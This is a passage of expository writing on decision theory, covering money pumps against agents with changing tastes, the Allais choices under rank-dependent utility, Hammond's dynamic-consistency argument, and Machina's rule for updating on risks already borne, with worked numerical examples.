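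It's debatable whether the sophisticated woman is a victim. She gives up 0.3 units to control what she does later, as someone might pay a bank to lock up his savings, because she prefers 0.5 at date 3 to the 0.2 she would otherwise get. Nobody has to profit from this or deceive her. But she could have had 0.8 at date 3 by doing nothing at either date, so she ends up with what Gustafsson calls a souring of something that was available throughout.

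### Safe without being separable

Some people with changing tastes and non-separable preferences are safe in competitive markets. Selden and Wei give an example, one version of which is

U₁ = ∜(c₁c₂) + √(c₁c₃)

U₂ = √c₂ + √c₃

where ∜ means the fourth root. At date 1, the way this woman ranks futures depends on what she consumes at that date, so her preferences aren't additive. At date 2, date 1 no longer matters to her. Her later preferences therefore don't continue her earlier ones.

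Suppose she has 12 units of wealth and every price is 1. If she is naive, she consumes 6 at date 1 and plans to consume 0.67 at date 2 and 5.33 at date 3. At date 2, she instead splits the remaining 6 units equally between dates 2 and 3.

If she is sophisticated, she knows at date 1 that she will divide what is left equally. Both terms of U₁ then increase with c₁(12 − c₁), which is largest when c₁ is 6. She therefore also consumes 6, 3 and 3, so foresight changes her plan but not her consumption. She uses all 12 units in both cases.

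Selden and Wei call such a person *effectively consistent*. At all prices and levels of wealth, she consumes the same amounts whether she is naive or sophisticated. Someone whose tastes never changed could also have made the same choices. In this case, someone with those unchanging tastes would rank streams by c₁(√c₂ + √c₃)².

Selden and Wei describe two families of effectively consistent preferences, and prove that when every consumer's preferences belong to one of them, there is a competitive equilibrium without Dutch books. In one of the families, what a person consumes at date 1 can affect her preferences at date 2. Time-separability is therefore sufficient for avoiding Dutch books, but not necessary. Selden and Wei leave open whether other preferences are effectively consistent. They also mention an example suggesting that without time-separability, a competitive equilibrium of the kind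 Laibson and Yariv study may not exist, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing.

Effective consistency doesn't protect the woman from a trader who deals with her alone. Suppose she is naive and due to receive 6, 3 and 3 at dates 1, 2 and 3. At date 1 she prefers 6, 0.67 and 5.33, so he can charge her a small fee to switch. At date 2 she prefers the original 3 and 3, so he can charge her again to switch back.

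The present-biased man is effectively consistent too. In a market, he consumes what he would have consumed if he had always ranked streams by

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

With 6 units to spend, the best stream by this formula is 3, 2 and 1, which is also what he consumes. We therefore can't tell from his consumption alone that he changed his mind, but we could tell from what he bought in advance. At date 1 he arranges to receive 1.5 units at each of dates 2 and 3, and at date 2 he trades again. A man who always used the new formula would arrange for 2 and 1 from the start.

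Yariv and Laibson found that, under mild conditions, a model of people with stable tastes can explain any pattern of demand in a market. If people's tastes actually change, though, the model will poorly predict what they do in other markets. So the fact that people in a market keep their wealth is poor evidence that their preferences are consistent over time.

### Losing without a pump

Someone can also do badly in a market without losing any wealth. Laibson considers a sophisticated version of the present-biased man who is due to receive 2.5, 2 and 1.5. In a competitive market where every price is 1, he ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a Dutch book, because he gains half a unit at date 1 and loses half a unit at date 3. But he is worse off by his own ranking at every date:

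| | If he kept 2.5, 2, 1.5 | With 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| His score at date 1 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| His score at date 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| His consumption at date 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

He trades at date 1 because he knows he would not keep his current holdings. If he refused, he would reach date 2 with 2 and 1.5 and exchange them for 2.33 and 1.17. That outcome scores only 1.42 by his date-1 ranking, so he prefers to consume more at date 1, before his preferences change.

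He would do better if he could bind himself at date 1 to keep the original stream. Laibson doubts this is easy. A contract would have to allow for unexpected events, a third party might help him get out of it, and an irreversible contract is risky if he has made a mistake. A naive man wouldn't see any need for such a contract. He would also end up with 3, 2 and 1, while believing at date 1 that the market had made him better off.

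Markets without Dutch books can also be inefficient, meaning that a different distribution of consumption would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Erzo Luttmer and Mariotti study people whose tastes change but whose preferences are additive at each date. They show that, for almost all endowments, a sequence of competitive markets is efficient by people's initial preferences only if those preferences are locally homothetic. Roughly, this means that small changes in a person's wealth don't change the share of it she allots to each date.

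The form of the contracts matters as well as the number of competitors. In Laibson and Yariv's markets, a unit of consumption at a given date has one price. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* instead considers competing lenders who offer a loan with a menu of repayment plans, from which the borrower chooses later. A lender can include one plan to influence what she expects to do and a different plan to influence what she actually does.

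Suppose a lender gives a woman $180 today and lets her repay either $100 next month or $180 the month after. She gives anything in the future half the weight of the same thing today. When she signs, both repayments are in the future, so she prefers to repay the $100 and expects that she will. Next month, she counts the $180 due a month later as $90, so she chooses it over paying $100 immediately.

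If the interest rate is zero, the lender breaks even, so competition can't improve the borrower's terms by reducing his profit. She loses no wealth either, since she repays exactly what she borrowed. But she borrowed $180 because she thought it would cost her $100. If the contract had a single interest rate for postponing repayment, the lender couldn't offer her such a large discount on a plan he knew she wouldn't choose.

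Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as contracts get longer. In their equilibrium, consumption is smooth at every date except the last, which matters less as the contract lengthens. The market's structure can therefore matter as much as a person's preferences. Someone with present bias may lose wealth to a monopolist, keep it in a competitive market but spend it at the wrong times, or, under a long enough contract, come close to the consumption stream that is best by her long-run preferences.

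## The sequential argument against preferences that are not separable across states

The present-biased man went back on his plan because his tastes changed over time. A person whose preferences aren't separable across states can also go back on a plan because she has learned something, even though her tastes and her attitude to risk haven't changed. The usual example comes from Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described a pair of choices that many people find natural but that expected utility theory forbids.

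### The Allais choices

Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A woman must choose between the sure $1 million and the mixed gamble in the table below. Separately, she must choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Mixed gamble | $1m | $5m | $0 |
| 11% chance of $1m | $0 | $1m | $1m |
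| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people take the sure $1 million because the mixed gamble could leave them with nothing. But they prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million, since they will probably win nothing either way and $5 million is a much bigger prize.

In each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option she takes, so state-separability requires her to ignore them. On the other tickets, the sure million pays the same as the 11% chance of $1 million, and the mixed gamble pays the same as the 10% chance of $5 million. So if she prefers the sure million, she should also prefer the 11% chance.

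She might answer that winning nothing is worse when she has just turned down a sure million, so the two zeros on ticket 100 are different outcomes. Her choices would then be compatible with state-separability. But according to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), we can also imagine someone who makes the same choices and cares only about money. We will assume the woman is such a person.

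To follow her through a decision tree, we need to know how she ranks lotteries. One way to calculate an expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. *Rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, replaces each of these probabilities p with a weight. Let her weight be p², and let her utilities be 0 for $0, 0.6 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million. Her scores are:

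- Sure million: 0.600
- Mixed gamble: 0.99² × 0.6 + 0.10² × 0.4 = 0.592
- 10% chance of $5 million: 0.10² × 1 = 0.0100
- 11% chance of $1 million: 0.11² × 0.6 = 0.0073

She therefore makes both of Allais's choices. Squaring the probabilities makes the last percentage point before certainty very valuable. Going from a 100% chance of winning something to a 99% chance lowers the weight by 0.0199, while going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021. With unsquared probabilities, the mixed gamble would score 0.634 and she would gamble both times.

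This formula has philosophical defenders. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that people who follow a closely related rule are rational.

### The same choice in a tree

Now suppose the woman learns the result in two stages. She first hears whether the ticket is numbered 1 to 89. If it is, she gets $1 million. If it isn't, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. The gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

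Before the draw, she can plan to take the $1 million at that square or plan to gamble. The first plan gives her $1 million on every ticket, which scores 0.600. The second gives her the mixed gamble, which scores 0.592, so she plans to take the $1 million.

Suppose she then hears that the ticket is above 89. The gamble now scores (10/11)² = 0.826 and the $1 million still scores 0.6, so if she judges the options afresh, she gambles, against her plan. Her formula and utilities have not changed. Before the draw, the gamble added only a 10% chance of $5 million, to which she gives very little weight, and took away her certainty of winning. When she chooses, the chance of $5 million has risen to 10/11.

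If tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing instead, she plans to gamble, because 0.0100 is more than 0.0073, and she keeps to that plan at the square. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* describes a woman called Frieda, who also makes the Allais choices but prefers the $1 million at the square. Frieda therefore keeps to her plan when tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million and breaks it when they pay nothing.

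Everyone who makes the Allais choices has this problem in one of the two trees. Both trees offer the same options at the square, so a person who looks only ahead makes the same choice in both. She gets either the sure million and the 11% chance or the mixed gamble and the 10% chance, so she can't get the pair she wanted, which was the sure million and the 10% chance.

### Paying to get less whatever happens

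A trader can turn a broken plan into a loss. Suppose the woman is naive and holds the mixed gamble. Before the draw, he offers her the sure million in exchange for the gamble and a fee of $1,000, and she accepts. If the ticket turns out to be above 89, he offers her the gamble back for another $1,000, and she accepts again.

| Ticket | If she keeps the mixed gamble | If she accepts every offer |
|---|---|---|
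| 1–89 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| 90–99 | $5,000,000 | $4,998,000 |
| 100 | $0 | −$2,000 |

She is worse off on every ticket than if she had ignored him. If he gets to make both offers, she ends with her original gamble minus two fees, so he has money-pumped her.

A sophisticated woman refuses the first trade because she foresees that she would trade back. But her foresight makes her vulnerable to another offer, as it did the job candidate who would pay the dean to let her keep her contract. Suppose that, in the tree where the low tickets pay $1 million, someone offers before the draw to hold her to her plan for $10,000. If she refuses, she expects to gamble, so she faces the mixed gamble, which scores 0.592. If she pays, she gets $990,000 on every ticket. If her utility is linear between $0 and $1 million, $990,000 scores 0.594, so she accepts the offer. She would pay up to about $13,200.

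Yet she could have had the full $1 million on every ticket by refusing the offer and then taking the $1 million if the ticket was above 89. She has suffered a *sure loss*, which means that in every event she ends with less than another course of action would have given her. Frieda can suffer one too, because when the low tickets pay nothing, she pays to bind herself to gambling, although she could have gambled for free.

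This is more damaging than the broken plan alone. Someone who doesn't mind ending with a lottery she ranked lower an hour ago should still mind having $990,000 instead of $1 million. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Katie Steele criticises Hammond's argument and proposes a sure-loss argument of this kind as a better way to achieve his aims.

### Hammond's argument

Hammond's own argument doesn't mention fees or traders. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts from how a person behaves in decision trees and derives the axioms of expected utility theory. For cases where the probabilities are known, his premises are roughly these:

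1. **All trees.** She has some way of choosing in every finite decision tree, whatever outcomes we put at the ends of its branches.
2. **Consistency in subtrees.** What she chooses at a square stays the same if we cut away everything before it and present the rest as a tree of its own.
3. **Independence from structure.** Which lottery she ends up with depends only on which lotteries the whole tree makes available. The order of the choices and chance events makes no difference.
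4. **Continuity.** Tiny changes in the probabilities don't make her behaviour jump.

The second premise is node-separability. Hammond uses "consequentialism" for behaviour that satisfies the third premise, though many later writers use it for the second.

The first three premises imply that her preferences are transitive. Suppose that, like the job candidate, she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we offer her all three at once, she has to choose one, say A. We can instead give her a tree in which she first either takes B or goes on to a choice between A and C. If she goes on, she takes C, by the second premise, so she never ends up with A in this tree. But the tree offers the same three options, so by the third premise she should end up with A. Whichever option she takes from the three, we can build a similar tree in which she never gets it.

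The independence axiom takes only a few more steps.

1. Suppose she would choose a lottery P over a lottery Q if those were her only options.
2. Put this choice inside a larger tree. With probability α she gets to choose between P and Q, and otherwise she gets some third lottery, R. By the second premise she still chooses P.
3. Now let her choose at the start between "P with probability α, otherwise R" and "Q with probability α, otherwise R". These are the lotteries that the larger tree made available, so by the third premise she chooses the one with P.

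Her preference between P and Q therefore settles her preference between the two mixtures, whatever R is. In the Allais case, α is 0.11, P is the gamble at the square, Q is the $1 million, and R is $1 million in one tree and nothing in the other. If she always obeys these premises, changing R can't reverse her choice. If she also satisfies continuity, her behaviour must maximise expected utility.

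The first premise is stronger than it might seem. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, also allows an unrestricted range of finite trees. If "nothing, after turning down a sure million" is a separate outcome, it isn't clear how it could come at the end of a tree that never offers a sure million.

The third premise combines two ideas that are easier to assess separately. One is that she treats a lottery in stages as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, which is the reduction of compound lotteries. The other is that she does in the tree what she would have chosen to do at the start, which is dynamic consistency. Etchart-Vincent restates the result in the terms that Edi Karni and David Schmeidler used in 1991, which keep these ideas apart:

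*Suppose a person's preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, and she satisfies reduction and node-separability. Then she is dynamically consistent in every tree exactly when her preferences satisfy independence.*

The example of the woman with the tickets shows what goes wrong without independence. The other half of the theorem covers the case where independence holds. Learning that the ticket is above 89 then removes only a part of the lottery that both plans shared, so it can't change which plan she prefers.

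The outcomes in the theorem can be anything, including complete histories. If they are histories, the theorem requires the agent to rank lotteries over them by expected utility but, as with the curry eater, doesn't restrict how she ranks the histories themselves. So even if the argument succeeds, her preferences over time needn't be separable or additive.

### What someone can give up

Someone who wants to keep the Allais choices, and whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, has three options:

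- She can give up node-separability, either because the risks she has already borne still matter to her, as in Mark Machina's account, or because she keeps to her plan resolutely, as in Edward McClennen's.
- She can accept that she is dynamically inconsistent and use foresight to limit the damage.
- She can give up reduction, and treat a lottery in two stages as different from the same lottery in one.

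### Is a plan available if she won't carry it out?

A sophisticated woman can deny that she lost anything by paying the $10,000. She knows that she would gamble at the square, so she never had the option of reaching it and taking the $1 million. Her options were $990,000 for sure and the mixed gamble, and she took the one she preferred. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* credits this kind of defence to Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) and a later paper of his.

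The potential addict could not stop drinking once she started, but the woman with the tickets has nothing except her own preference to stop her from taking the $1 million. If she says she can't take it because she always does what she prefers at the time, she is relying on a rule of choice that itself needs a defence.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that what could support that rule also undermines the case against her. Suppose lotteries are among her ends, so she may want one more than another for its own sake. Then at the square it makes sense for her to choose the lottery she prefers. But on this view even a sure loss need not be a mistake, because someone might love certainty so much that she prefers a guaranteed prize to a gamble that pays more whatever happens.

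Suppose instead that she values only outcomes as ends, and lotteries only as means to them. Then paying $10,000 for nothing is clearly a mistake, but it no longer matters much whether she follows her preference between lotteries at the square. A creature that wants only cookies could reasonably give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100, or refuse, since neither choice obviously serves its desire for cookies better. In the same way, the woman could take the $1 million although she feels more drawn to the gamble. She would then avoid the sure loss without having to change her preferences.

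To reject this tolerance about risk, a defender of expected utility would need a separate argument that only one attitude to the cookies is rational. That argument would be enough to show that the Allais choices are irrational, without the sure loss.

Hammond's premises face a similar difficulty. If the agent's ends at each moment are the lotteries still open to her, she has good reason to satisfy node-separability, but no reason to care whether her choice fits a ranking of lotteries that are no longer open. If her ends are the lotteries she faced at the start, she has good reason to carry out the plan she ranked highest, but then she should take the $1 million even though she would prefer the gamble if she considered only the lotteries still open to her.

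The *Editors' Note* to the 1988 discussion of Seidenfeld's paper explains that he argued that giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, but that Isaac Levi's way of giving up the ordering axiom doesn't. His argument uses the principle that if an agent would be indifferent between two options at a later point in a decision tree, replacing one with the other shouldn't change which plans are acceptable.

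A sophisticated woman who makes the Allais choices can violate this principle. If her utility is also linear between $1 million and $5 million, then at the square she is indifferent between the gamble and about $3.26 million for sure. Before the draw, she chooses between a sure million, which scores 0.6, and a tree that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89 and leads to the gamble otherwise. The tree scores 0.592, so she takes the sure million. If we replace the gamble with $3.26 million, the tree scores 0.6 + 0.11² × 0.226 = 0.603, so she enters it.

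McClennen objected that using this principle against someone who rejects independence begs the question, and that seems right. The agent has predicted her later choices correctly in both trees, so her foresight is not at fault. She holds, as people who reject independence always have, that how good a gamble is depends on what it is combined with.

### Giving up reduction

She could also obey the substitution principle and change how she scores trees instead. Sarin and Wakker's *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (1998) describes the usual method, a form of backward induction called *folding back*, in which she replaces each gamble with the sure amount she finds equally good.

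With this method, she replaces the gamble at the square with $3.26 million, so the plan to gamble scores 0.603 and the plan to take the $1 million scores 0.600. She therefore plans to gamble and does so when the time comes, and nobody can sell her a contract that binds her to do otherwise. If she hears the result of the draw all at once, however, she still scores the mixed gamble at 0.592 and takes the sure million. She keeps the Allais choices, satisfies node-separability and carries out her plans.

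In return, she has to care about when she hears things. She scores the mixed gamble at 0.592 in one stage and at 0.603 in two, although the chances of each prize are the same. In other cases, hearing the result in stages makes things worse for her. Suppose she has an even chance of $5 million, which scores 0.5² = 0.25. The prize depends on a draw from one of two equally likely urns, and someone offers to tell her beforehand which one it is. One urn gives her a ¾ chance of winning and the other a ¼ chance. She can't do anything with the news, but folding back gives

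0.25² + 0.5² × (0.75² − 0.25²) = 0.1875

The sure amount of money she values as much as her prospect has fallen from about $417,000 to about $313,000, so she would pay a lot not to hear about the urn.

If someone who cares only about money pays for silence, she has less money on every ticket than if she had let the man tell her and ignored him. She has avoided one sure loss by accepting another. She can deny that the payment is a loss by saying that she wanted not to know for a while and bought that, but then she cares about more than money.

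Some people have reasons to care about chances as well as prizes. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Someone who values chances this way may not want to learn too early that a half-chance has come to nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that, in the right circumstances, it can be reasonable to give up reduction and node-separability for such reasons. Their main examples concern fairness and unknown probabilities, where it is easier to see what the person cares about than in the ticket case.

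Rank-dependent utility also fits poorly with folding back. Sarin and Wakker consider someone who uses formulas of one type at every circle in a tree, and ask whether a formula of the same type also describes how she ranks whole plans. With rank-dependent utility, it does only if she departs from expected utility in at most one stage. So if she squares her probabilities at every circle, no rank-dependent ranking of whole plans yields her choices. By contrast, someone who considers several probability distributions possible, and judges each option by its worst expected utility, can use that rule at every stage.

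### What early news is worth

Economists who study saving gave up reduction for a different purpose. In the discounted sum, the same function u determines how willing a person is to move consumption between dates and how much she dislikes risk. Many economists wanted to set the two separately. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed preferences in which

value today = F(consumption today, expected value tomorrow)

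where the value tomorrow is calculated in the same way from that day on. If F is linear in the expected value, this is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise it can matter to her when she learns what she will consume. The version economists use most, from Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989) and Philippe Weil (1990), has one parameter for time and another for risk.

Suppose a woman will consume 4 at date 2 and either 1 or 9 at date 3, with equal probability. She scores a certain pair of amounts, c₂ at date 2 and c₃ at date 3, as (√c₂ + √c₃)². She dislikes risk, and values an even chance of x or y at their harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), which is lower than their average.

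- If she learns the result at date 3, she treats that date's consumption as worth 1.8, the harmonic mean of 1 and 9. Her score is (2 + √1.8)² = 11.2.
- If she learns it at date 2, her score from then on will be (2 + 1)² = 9 or (2 + 3)² = 25. The harmonic mean of these is 13.2.

She consumes the same amounts either way, but she prefers to know early. Doubling her consumption at both dates would double her score, so we can calculate that she would give up about 16% of her consumption at both dates to hear the news one date earlier. If she used square roots for risk as well as for time, both scores would be 16 and she wouldn't give up anything.

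She has no practical use for the news because her consumption is already fixed. Early news about income, by contrast, could help her decide how much to save. In 2014, Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated how much people in a well-known model of financial markets would give up for early news they could not use. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) report in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* that the answer was about 30% of lifetime consumption.

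That figure depends on one set of assumptions about how risky future consumption is. But it is hard to believe that anyone would pay so much, and an experiment by Thomas Meissner and Philipp Pfeiffer (2022) also counts against the model. Roughly 40% of their subjects were indifferent about when they learned the result. They also measured each subject's attitudes to time and risk and calculated what the model implied the subject would pay. These predictions were negatively correlated with what subjects were willing to pay.

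Kreps and Porteus's formula doesn't by itself produce the Allais choices, because it uses expected values at each date. But it shows that giving up reduction can be a large disadvantage, even for someone with quite ordinary attitudes to time and risk.

### When savers can avoid the price

Kubler and colleagues ask whether a person can keep separate attitudes to time and risk, be indifferent to the timing of news, and still be dynamically consistent. The standard models can't provide all three in every decision tree. Larry Selden and Ivan Stux proposed a model in 1978 that provides the first two. For each future date, the person works out what sure amount she would consider today to be as good as her uncertain consumption on that date. She then adds up the utilities of those amounts. In the example above, consumption at date 3 is worth 1.8 to her whether she will learn the result at date 2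 or date 3, so she won't pay for early news.

But she may break her plans. Suppose she has an even chance of good or bad luck, and will learn which at date 2. With bad luck she gets 9 at date 2 and 1 at date 3. With good luck she can choose between two pairs of amounts for those dates.

| If lucky, she takes | Score at date 1 | Score at date 2, once she knows |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 9 | 3.70 | 5.00 |
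| 9, then 3 | 4.22 | 4.73 |

At date 1 she plans to take 9 and then 3, because the bad-luck case already gives date 3 a low score, and consuming more at that date in the good-luck case would raise that score only a little. Once she knows she is lucky, the bad-luck case no longer affects her scores, and she prefers 4 and then 9. Her preference reverses as it does in the Allais tree, so a trader could again charge her for holding her to her plan.

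Kubler and colleagues look at a less artificial problem, in which a person decides at each date how much to consume and how to invest the rest. They use standard formulas for time and risk preferences, under which a person with twice the wealth consumes twice as much and doubles each investment. She is then consistent exactly when the risk-adjusted value she places on her investment return is the same at every point she could reach on a given date. This value can differ between dates but can't depend on her luck so far. Her best mix of investments is then the same after good and bad luck, so she has no reason to revise her plan. Under this condition, she buys exactly what someone with the corresponding Kreps–Porteus preferences would buy, although only that person would pay to get news early.

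Real returns may not satisfy this condition, though some well-known models of saving assume a stronger one, that returns are independent across dates and have the same probabilities at each. When the weaker condition fails, her plans can change and she loses something. Kubler and colleagues calculated this loss using one set of asset prices from earlier research and a fairly high aversion to risk. It was very small for people who are reluctant to move consumption between dates, about 1% for those somewhat more willing, and about 4% for those very willing. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly with the 30%, because the assumptions about risk differ.

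So a saver may be able to avoid both paying for early news and most of the loss from changing her plans. This doesn't protect her from a trader who can design the tree, because he can choose one that fails the condition. Laibson and Yariv found a similar kind of safety in competitive markets.

### Whose tree is it?

All these arguments assume that the person thinks she faces the decision tree that the theorist has drawn. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects to this assumption. Hill argues that a person plans for the possibilities she envisages, so consistency should require her plans to agree with her later preferences only in those possibilities, not in others that the theorist finds convenient.

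Hill studies *ambiguity*, where a person doesn't know the probabilities, and his example follows one that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An investor knows that a new drug has a ⅓ chance of performing regularly, but doesn't know how the remaining ⅔ divides between good and bad performance. She can bet $10 million on "regular" or on "good". If both bets also pay out when the drug performs badly, she prefers the bet on "good", which then has a known ⅔ chance of winning. If neither does, she prefers the bet on "regular", which has a known ⅓ chance. Her choices violate state-separability in the same way as those in Allais's example.

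Suppose she judges each bet by its worst expected payoff. When "bad" also pays, the bet on "good" is worth $6.7 million and the bet on "regular" only $3.3 million, so she plans to bet on "good". Then she learns that the drug doesn't perform badly. The bet on "good" might now have no chance of winning, while the bet on "regular" still has at least a ⅓ chance, so she switches to the bet on "regular".

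But this is a broken plan only if the only thing she expected to learn was whether the performance was bad. She might have thought that the company could also publish nothing. She would then have been planning for at least two situations. In one of them she would still prefer to bet on "good", which agrees with her original preference. Hill proves that people with such preferences can satisfy both node-separability and dynamic consistency, if we apply consistency to the tree they have in mind.

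Hill shows that if she does expect exactly the announcement in the theorist's tree, consistency restricts what she can believe about the drug beforehand, and that with the permitted beliefs she wouldn't have Ellsberg's preferences. He concludes that anyone who has those preferences must have a different tree in mind. A critic could reply that she has the theorist's tree in mind and is inconsistent. Hill's result rules this out only if we assume that she is consistent, so it shows that we can interpret her as consistent, but not that she is.

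His reply helps people more when they don't know what they will learn. An investor often can't say what a company will publish, and learning it may reasonably change what she thinks about the drug. But the woman with the tickets knows the odds exactly. The trader can put her in the decision tree where she breaks her plan just by telling her, truthfully, that before she chooses he will announce whether the number is above 89.

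## Machina's account: preferences that take account of risks already borne

The woman with the tickets breaks her plan because, once she hears that the number is above 89, she judges the gamble and the $1 million as if tickets 1 to 89 had never existed. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denies that she has to judge them this way.

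Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* discusses Machina's reply alongside an older version of the argument, by Howard Raiffa (1968). A man will draw a ball from an urn at nine o'clock. The urn holds 89 orange balls, which correspond to tickets 1 to 89, and 11 white balls, which give him the choice between $1 million and the gamble. Raiffa asks whether the man's choice after drawing a white ball would depend on what an orange ball would have paid. He also asks whether the choice the man would announce at 8.55 would differ from the one he would make at 9.05. Someone who answers no to both questions must announce the same choice at 8.55 whatever the orange prize is, so he can't make the Allais choices.

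Machina agrees that the choice shouldn't change between 8.55 and 9.05, but he doesn't accept that the orange prize must be irrelevant. It mattered to the man at 8.55, and the argument assumes that it stops mattering once he has drawn a white ball. Machina calls this assumption consequentialism, and it is what we have called node-separability. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes Machina's abstract, where he describes it as essentially "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject".

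Lotito explains the diagnosis by splitting the independence axiom into two properties, as Machina does. *Replacement separability* means that if replacing one part of a lottery with another improves one lottery, it improves every lottery. *Mixture separability* means that such a replacement is an improvement exactly when she prefers the new part on its own. Mixture separability implies replacement separability, which the Allais choices violate. So when the argument has her choose at the square by comparing the options there on their own, it relies on mixture separability, which she is known to lack.

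### The conditional rule

Suppose she had a probability p of reaching a square, and would otherwise have received a lottery r. At the square she can choose q or q′. On Machina's rule, she prefers q to q′ exactly when she ranked

pq + (1 − p)r above pq′ + (1 − p)r

at the start. Here pq + (1 − p)r is the lottery that gives her q with probability p and r otherwise. She crosses out the plans she can no longer carry out and keeps the others in their original order.

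For the woman who squares probabilities, p is 0.11 and r is whatever tickets 1 to 89 pay. If they pay $1 million, she still scores the $1 million at 0.600 and the gamble at 0.592 after she hears the news, so she takes the $1 million. If they pay nothing, she scores the gamble at 0.0100 and the $1 million at 0.0073, so she gambles. Both choices follow her original plan, which gives her a sure $1 million in the first tree and a 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

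The trader can still charge her $1,000 to exchange the mixed gamble for the sure million. But when he offers the gamble back for another $1,000, she refuses, because keeping what she has scores 0.599 and accepting scores 0.591. She also refuses to pay $10,000 for a contract that would hold her to her plan, because the contract scores 0.594 and she expects 0.600 without it.

She also wouldn't pay to avoid news. Suppose she has an even chance of $5 million that depends on one of two urns. Her score stays at 0.25 when someone tells her which urn it is, because she still counts the urn she didn't get. When she folded back, learning which urn it was lowered her score to 0.19.

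Machina compares four kinds of people, each labelled with a Greek letter. Those who follow his rule are the *γ-people*. Suppose all four would gamble if they faced only the choice at the square, and all except the expected-utility maximiser would make the Allais choices if the draw happened all at once.

| | If low tickets pay $1m | If low tickets pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | Plans to gamble, and does | Plans to gamble, and does |
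| Naive chooser | Plans to take $1m, then gambles | Plans to gamble, and does |
| Sophisticated chooser | Plans to gamble, and does | Plans to gamble, and does |
| γ-person | Plans to take $1m, and does | Plans to gamble, and does |

As Lotito points out, the sophisticated chooser acts in these trees as the expected-utility maximiser does. Lotito also considers γ-people substantially equivalent to resolute choosers, and the two do make the same choices. But a γ-person has no contrary preference to resist at the square, since by then she prefers the $1 million.

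### The mother and the treat

In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) retells Machina's best-known example. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. She announces that Abigail will get it on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin suggests that she toss it again.

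Before the first toss, the mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright. If she now ignored the toss that has already happened, she would have to agree to Benjamin's request for a second. She would also have to agree to a third if Abigail won the second, and Abigail could make the same request whenever Benjamin won, so the mother might never hand over the treat.

On Machina's rule, she also counts the tails branch, where Benjamin would have got the treat. If she gives it to Abigail now, each child will have had an even chance. If she tosses again, Benjamin will have had a ¾ chance overall, and if she simply gives him the treat, he will have been certain to get it. She likes even chances best, so she gives the treat to Abigail.

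A natural objection is that the story describes the outcomes incompletely. Abigail getting the treat because she won a fair toss is different from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. If we count these as separate outcomes, the mother can maximise expected utility while considering only what can still happen. After heads, she prefers giving the treat to the child who won it to taking it away from her. Gul and Lantto set the example aside for a similar reason. They think it depends on fairness and on the prize being indivisible, and so is perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

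Machina's defenders could reply that anyone who uses the new description concedes their point, because it includes in the outcome a fact about a branch that never happened. They seem right about the mother, who cares whether each child had a chance. The chance Benjamin has already had is a good reason not to give him another. Bradley and Stefánsson's suggestion that a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half the good would explain why. But the woman with the tickets cares only about her own money, so the mother's refusal to toss again gives her no reason to turn down a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

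### Yesterday's dinner and yesterday's risk

Machina treats a risk that someone has borne as consumed but still relevant to her preferences. The comparison with consumption is formally exact. The curry eater ranks her remaining dinners in the order in which she ranked the whole histories containing them, and a γ-person ranks her remaining options in the order in which she ranked the whole lotteries containing them. The argument that no trader can pump the curry eater also applies to the γ-person, as long as she knows the whole tree from the start.

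The obvious difference is that a meal affects the person who eats it. If the ticket is number 95, the woman never received what number 40 would have paid, yet that amount changes how much the gamble is worth to her. The table uses the same utilities as before to show the sure amount that she would find exactly as good as the gamble once she knows that the ticket is above 89.

| Tickets 1–89 would have paid | The gamble is worth |
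|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.26 million |
| $1 million | $936,000 |
| $5 million | $4.04 million |

She has the same options and the same savings in all three rows, but she turns the gamble down only in the middle one. Her caution doesn't simply increase with the size of the forgone prize, since she gambles if the low tickets would have paid $5 million. In the middle row, taking the $1 million would guarantee her $1 million on every ticket, but she already knows that 89 of those tickets weren't drawn.

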